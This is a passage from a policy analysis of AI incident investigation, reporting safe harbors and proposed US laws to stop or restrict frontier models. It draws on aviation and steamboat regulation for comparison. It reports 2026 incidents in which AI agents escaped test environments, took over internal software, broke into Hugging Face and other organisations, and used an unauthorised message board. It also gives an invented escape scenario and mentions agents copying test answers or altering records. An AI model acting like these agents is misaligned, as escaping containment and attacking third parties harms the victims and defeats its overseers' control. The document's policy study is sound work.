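Under the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to give investigators editorial independence and the level of access the NTSB can demand after a plane crash, or Congress to compel companies to do so when an incident is severe enough. The reader criticized OpenAI, not the researchers, who stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

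In November, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). From 2022, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and industry experts who studied major cyberattacks. An executive order created the board, which had no power to demand documents, and the new administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish, although it would still need funding every year.

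AI incident investigators would have an advantage over crash investigators because they could run the same model in the same test many times and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or whether the task was possible. Outsiders could use this method to check claims such as OpenAI's finding that its agents behaved worst on tasks that may have been impossible. They would need access to the model as well as the transcripts. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to both.

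Publishing reports would be harder than in aviation. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help criminals do the same, and the organizations the agents attacked may not have fixed their weaknesses. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names from its October disclosure for this reason and at their request. An AI board would probably have to write a full report for developers and officials and a shorter one for the public.

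The board would also have to choose its cases, because nobody could investigate every time an agent goes beyond its instructions. Companies and regulators could ignore even its good reports, as the FAA ignored some of the NTSB's recommendations.

### Whether reports should be safe to make

A safe harbor is a government's promise not to use information against people who report it in good faith, or to use it only in limited ways. Hoefer explains that companies might want one because the facts in a useful report could help a victim's lawyer or a prosecutor show that the company was negligent. Such a report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and other developers need those facts to prevent a repeat.

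Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI agents broke into another firm's systems, and the firm hasn't noticed. Reporting the incident would cost the company $20 million in lawsuits and fines. If it stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds out and the company has to pay $50 million. The expected cost of silence is $5 million, so the company has a financial incentive not to report.

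If the government added a $200 million penalty for concealment, silence would cost the company an expected $25 million (10 percent of $250 million), and it would do better to report. But the chance of discovery could plausibly be only 1 percent, since the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In that case, silence would cost an expected $2.5 million even with the penalty, far less than reporting.

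A safe harbor that cut the cost of reporting to $2 million would not be enough by itself, because without the penalty, staying silent would cost the company only $500,000. With both the penalty and the safe harbor, the company saves money by reporting. So when incidents are hard to detect, the government may need both to penalize companies that hide them and to protect companies that report them.

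Opponents of safe harbors can reply that although the $20 million discourages honesty, some of it compensates the firm that the agent attacked, and the prospect of paying it gives developers a reason to prevent break-ins. A company could also report an incident in order to keep the facts out of court. OpenAI and Anthropic both made damaging disclosures in 2026 without any special protection, although OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had already announced the breach. These disclosures don't settle whether companies need protection, since we can't count the incidents they kept to themselves.

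### What aviation's reporting system shows

The best-tested safe harbor is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

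The FAA began collecting confidential reports in 1975. Many pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which could not punish them, to run the system from 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database.

The protection has conditions. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license as long as:

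- the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the pilot has not committed another violation in the past five years

People now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA has received more than two million in total. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes when a trusted outsider collects the reports, but weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

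NASA does not verify most of the reports, and people choose whether to file them, so the number of reports about a danger doesn't show how common it is. A sudden increase could mean that pilots face more danger or that they have become more willing to report it. NASA can send alerts but can't make the FAA act on them.

Several features of the aviation reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can hide a reporter's identity because thousands of crews fly similar routes. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so their rivals could probably guess which one had filed a report. The aviation system also protects individuals from losing their licenses, while an AI company mainly fears lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. It might be easier to start with reports from employees. An engineer at an AI company who saw agents using an unauthorized message board could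 report it to a neutral body without first persuading a manager.

For more serious events, aviation law offers a compromise. Courts may not admit the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. An AI law could similarly keep a company's analysis of what went wrong out of such lawsuits while leaving its logs available as evidence. Engineers could then speculate freely about causes. Companies could still be sued, however, so some would remain reluctant to report.

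### From a report to a change in practice

The public learns about AI incidents in several ways, but none guarantees that developers will learn from the incidents. Public databases collect reports of harm from AI systems. CSET's 2024 *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* says they depend mainly on reports from citizens, volunteer data entry, and irregular donations. Shoppers wrongly flagged by a biased facial-recognition system may complain, which lets these databases record the problem, but a break-in during a private test can't be recorded until somebody announces it.

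In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on reporting systems in other industries and found no concerted federal effort to collect reports of AI incidents. They proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and complaints from the public. Such a system would suit the 2026 cases, in which the facts were spread among developers, a testing contractor and the organizations that the AI agents attacked.

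The large developers also have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found it unclear how much they used the agreement. In May 2026 the forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which recognizes that companies need to get timely warnings to the right people. Two months later, Anthropic began looking for break-ins because of OpenAI's public announcement.

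The forum is much weaker than INPO, which inspects its members' nuclear plants and has the NRC's backing. No federal agency can currently require all developers to address the cause of an AI incident, although several bills in Congress would create one that could.

The lesson about sealing off test environments has been adopted more widely than most. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly after July. Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing and set new conditions for contractors that test unreleased models without safeguards. By mid-October, less than three months after OpenAI's announcement, the three federal agencies were recommending strict limits on agents' network access, a speed that aviation regulators rarely match when a change costs money.

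But companies can ignore the recommendation, and those that follow it now could relax later if a rival gained ground by testing faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that preventing a race to the bottom requires coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. Nobody currently inspects test environments. The guidance encourages companies to work with outside auditors, but they choose the auditors themselves, and no public body would find out if an internet connection that a developer closed in July were open again the following spring.

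## Whether an AI regulator could act as fast as AI changes

Congress could set up an agency to inspect developers' test environments, but developers might be testing very different systems by the time the agency had written its rules. In June 2026 the government was restricting Anthropic's Fable 5, and by mid-November the company was selling Fable 5.2. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

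Federal rules usually take longer than the five months between those two versions of Fable. Most of the Interior Department's rules took less than a year from proposal to final version, but the Environmental Protection Agency rules that Pierce cited took an average of five and a half years, including the work before the proposal. A developer that released a new version every five months would release 13 in that time.

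Some rules would stay useful as AI changes. A requirement to cut test environments off from the internet should suit next year's models as well as this year's, but a list of approved monitoring software might be useless within a year. Rules go out of date mostly when they rely on numbers or named techniques that officials chose to fit the models available at the time.

### How a threshold goes out of date

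SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024, roughly the same models met both tests. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $155 million that year, and expected the cost to fall to about $31 million by 2029.

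A steady fall between those figures is about 28 percent a year, which would take the cost below $100 million within a year and a half. After that, a developer could have trained a model of the size lawmakers had in mind without being covered by the law. The actual cost seems to have fallen faster. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

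Better training methods cause a different problem by letting developers build equally capable models with less computing. An early version of SB 1047 addressed this by also covering any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Lawmakers dropped that clause under political pressure by the summer of 2024. Newsom then objected to the bill partly because smaller, specialized models could also be dangerous. The performance clause would have stayed useful longer than a fixed computing threshold, but developers would have found it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

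The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official could raise it by regulation but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if computing gets so cheap that small firms with harmless models start to exceed the threshold. But if somebody builds a dangerous model with less computing, the official could not lower the threshold to include it. The bill also directs the official to consider gains in efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold.

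Congress had a similar problem with steamboats, and took 33 years to create an agency that could update safety rules without a new law. After the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, Congress required inspections and "suitable" lifeboats without defining what was suitable or safe. The law was too vague to go out of date, but each inspector applied it differently. In 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, Congress passed a far more detailed law that listed permitted boiler materials and required pressure tests. Local officials still enforced it unevenly, and accidents continued. In 1871 Congress updated the boiler specifications and created a national inspection service with broad authority to write safety rules itself.

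### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create such an agency for AI. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act began as a joint bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had complained about June's export controls. Trahan has since issued a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out a detailed procedure for stopping a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger that the model will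 contribute to a single incident that exceeds the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in California's SB 53. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The procedure has several stages:

- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
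- The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
- Every order must state what would end it. The company can apply to have it lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

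The expiry dates work like sunset clauses for individual orders. They put the burden on the official who wants to keep a restriction, as critics of excess caution would want. But an order needs little evidence for the first 45 days. A provisional order requires no technical assessment, and courts generally couldn't review it until a final order replaced it. The secretary could also overrule the department's own head of AI security, and presidents could fire cabinet secretaries long before *Trump v. Slaughter*.

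This is still more process than Anthropic got in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this procedure would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could presumably avoid it by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as protecting trade secrets from a foreign rival.

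For routine checks, the FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, which would report at least every six months and tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor would lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had failed to act. These conditions would give assessors a reason to be strict and keep up with the technology, although developers would still choose which assessor to hire.

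The assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and therefore consider the harm of wrongly refusing it. The secretary's test for an emergency order covers only the danger.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent assessors. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

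The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its Democratic sponsors are Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. They published an outline in November and then a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

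The SAFE draft would also let the government slow AI down. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Limiting capability growth would give regulators time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrived. But if the limit were a mistake, it could do more harm than any other wrong refusal under these bills, because it would hold back every use of the better models, including in medicine. Officials would also need a measure of capability to enforce the limit, and that measure could go out of date as the computing threshold did.

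Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act in an emergency. Homeland Security would presumably need its own AI experts or have to borrow them from Commerce.

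| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | Commerce secretary | New regulator in Commerce, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security, in consultation with Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| On what evidence | A preliminary judgment of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Evaluations by independent assessors | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | A judgment that the system could cause catastrophic harm |
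| How quickly | At once, if there is no time for notice | The model stays unreleased until approval | Before use or release, or by emergency order | By emergency order |
| How a restriction ends | It lapses after 45 days, or after 90 if not renewed; the secretary must lift it earlier if the danger passes | The regulator approves the model | – | – |
| How incidents reach the rule-writers | Reports within 72 hours; a separate yearly review of the rules | – | Mandatory incident reports | – |
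| When it would start | First rules due in 180 days; most company duties after a year | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | – |

Dashes mark points that Hashim and colleagues don't cover.

### From incidents to rules

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is broader than California's. A company would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody died or was injured, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The new head of AI security would have to review every report from developers.

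After that, the path to a new rule is less certain. The same official must review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year, but that duty doesn't mention the incident reports. An official who had read about three escapes through the same kind of software could update the rules or leave them alone. Congress would get an annual report of anonymized, combined incident details, but the first isn't due until January 2028. Other developers could learn from it that escapes had happened, but they might not learn how.

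So far, incidents have influenced the proposed law more directly through members of Congress. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI models because of the breach. He hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. Subramanyam responded quickly, but if Congress has to amend a statute after each new kind of escape, it will be in the same position as it was with steamboats in 1852.

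### How soon any of this could start

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The House sent the July version of the FRONTIER Act to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Senate bills were no further along. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on that bill or on two others. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

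The bills would add further delays. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would take effect around December 2028. The FRONTIER Act allows only 180 days for its first rules, including the period for public comment. That looks optimistic, since most of the Interior Department's later rules took longer even though they were mostly less contentious.

The White House is moving much faster. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, less than three months after the task force first met. So an executive body can keep pace with AI releases, at least when it only has to issue a demand. But no law specifies what an auditor must check or how developers can challenge the demand, and the next president could drop it.

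### One escape under three kinds of regulator

An invented incident makes these designs easier to compare. During a test at an AI company, agents get onto the internet through a server that delivers software updates and copy passwords for a power company's network. They never use the passwords, so this is a near miss. The company had planned to release the model 30 days later. Without a government evaluator on site, it notices the escape after a week and then needs ten days to seal off the server. Two rival developers don't know they have the same weakness.

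*Approval before release.* The agency learns of the escape on day 30, when the company applies to release the model. An assessor spends 30 days testing it and the agency takes another 30 to decide, so approval comes on day 90. The agency makes sealed update servers a condition of approval. The rivals learn of the condition when they next apply, on about day 150, and fix their servers ten days later.

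Under standing supervision with stop powers, a government evaluator at the company sees a monitoring alert on day 2, and the commerce secretary suspends the tests on day 3. The company seals the server by day 12 and applies to have the order lifted. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary until day 26 to answer. By then the tests have been stopped for 23 days, so the release slips to day 53. The evaluator warns colleagues at the two rivals on day 3, and both rivals' servers are safe by day 13.

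In the reporting-only case, the company finds the escape on day 7 and reports it within 72 hours, by day 10. It seals the server by day 17 and releases the model on day 30, as planned. The government's annual report comes out on January 1, which is day 306 if the escape happened on March 1. If the report has enough detail to act on, the rivals fix their servers ten days later.

| | Approval before release | Standing supervision | Reporting only |
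|---|---|---|---|
| Government learns of the escape | Day 30 | Day 2 | Day 10 |
| Tests stop | If the company chooses | Day 3 | If the company chooses |
| Company seals its server | Day 17 | Day 12 | Day 17 |
| Company releases the model | Day 90 | Day 53 | Day 30 |
| Rivals seal their servers | Day 160 | Day 13 | Day 316 |
| Chance of an escape at a rival before then | 37% | 4% | 60% |

The last row assumes that each rival has a 1 percent chance of a similar escape every week until it fixes the server.

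Supervision is best at preventing a repeat, but mainly because the evaluators talk to one another. If an official in the reporting-only system read the company's report and warned its rivals on day 14, the rivals would seal their servers by day 24. The chance of another escape would fall from 60 percent to about 7 percent, without delaying anyone's release. Sending such warnings would require a few technically skilled officials and the authority to issue alerts, far less than a licensing agency needs.

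An alert would not help if the company carried on anyway. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations told Senate leaders in September that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). The events of July support this view. OpenAI resumed testing about two days after it found that agents had taken over internal software, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. A report filed at the 72-hour limit would have arrived at about the time the attack started. Even an official who was told immediately could not have kept the tests from resuming without the authority to stop them.

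Stop powers also don't cover every incident. Stolen passwords for a power network might well count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so the secretary could act in the invented case. If the agents had only copied the answers to a test from another company's website, the secretary probably could not. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a similar limit in the SAFE AI Act, whose emergency power is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The limit protects companies from needless stops, but it means the agency will often have to deal with near misses through its ordinary rules.

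### Where the lesson could get lost, and where a stop could become permanent

If AI systems needed approval before release, the lesson might exist only as a condition in one company's license. Rivals would have no reason to look for it, and if the agency kept its reasons confidential, a new official might not know what the condition was for. Such a condition is also the most likely to remain after it stops being useful. Staff would copy it into later approvals because nobody would want to be responsible for removing it, and companies might still have to file certifications for update servers years after they stopped using them.

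With standing supervision, much of what the agency learned would exist only in its evaluators' memories, and an AI company could hire them. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that is left to expire after 45 days. Congress would hear about such an order, but other developers and the public might not.

An emergency order could also outlast the emergency. In the invented case, suppose the secretary refuses to lift the order and makes it final on day 45. It then runs to day 135, and a single renewal extends it to day 225. With the tests suspended, nobody is collecting evidence that the model is now safe, so the secretary has little reason to reach a different finding, which is the hot stove effect again. By day 225 the company has probably moved on to a newer model and stopped contesting the order.

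Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. This makes sense because a company could otherwise escape an order by making a near copy. But it means a restriction based on one model's behavior could apply to a successor that nobody has tested for the same fault.

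The bill allows a partial remedy, because an order can restrict some uses of a model and permit others. The secretary could let the company keep testing the model in a sealed environment while a government evaluator watches, then use the results to decide whether to renew the order.

An agency that only collects reports imposes no restrictions that could become permanent. But the reports could pile up unread, or officials could reduce them to totals that help nobody. If an incident then frightened the White House, the government would have to improvise a response, as it did with the export controls in June.

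### Whether mistakes with AI can be undone

People who favor a light and fast system point out that software is easier to correct than a reactor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its safeguards for every user at once or switch it off entirely. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and the model still existed when the government changed its mind 18 days later. Adding a network filter doesn't require cutting through concrete, as changing a reactor can, so the strongest objection to late safety requirements for reactors mostly doesn't apply. It still applies to requirements about how a company trains a model, because meeting one afterwards could mean repeating a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars.

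Fixes to AI systems can also be tested faster than fixes to nuclear reactors. Suppose that agents escape in 1 of every 1,000 test runs and the company thinks it has fixed the cause. If the fix had done nothing, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 more runs without an escape, so 3,000 runs without one are good evidence that it worked. A company might do that many in a day. After Three Mile Island, American reactors took more than four decades to accumulate about 4,500 reactor-years of operation.

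That evidence is reliable only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use and the agents haven't altered the records. A company that can fix something quickly may also be tempted to fix it badly. OpenAI's quick repairs in July did not prevent the attack.

The case for more caution starts with the fact that models can be copied. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and thieves could steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. Nobody can recall those copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to get around it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was running it independently.

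Publishing weights has real benefits, and critics of SB 1047 worried that fear of liability would stop developers from sharing models that smaller firms and researchers build on. But wrongly allowing a release is a much worse error than wrongly delaying one, because the agency can never undo the release. If it wrongly holds back a set of weights for 90 days, the public loses three months of use, and the developer can then publish them.

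Shutting down a model also can't reverse some of the harm it causes. A company could act within minutes of learning that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon, but the weapon would still exist. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both such cases and $1 billion in property damage, for which insurance or a court award could at least partly compensate. For property damage, an agency can reasonably allow a model on the market, watch it closely and step in if something goes wrong. If a model might help someone make a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the agency would have to find that out in tests before release, because the first incident might be the one it was trying to prevent.
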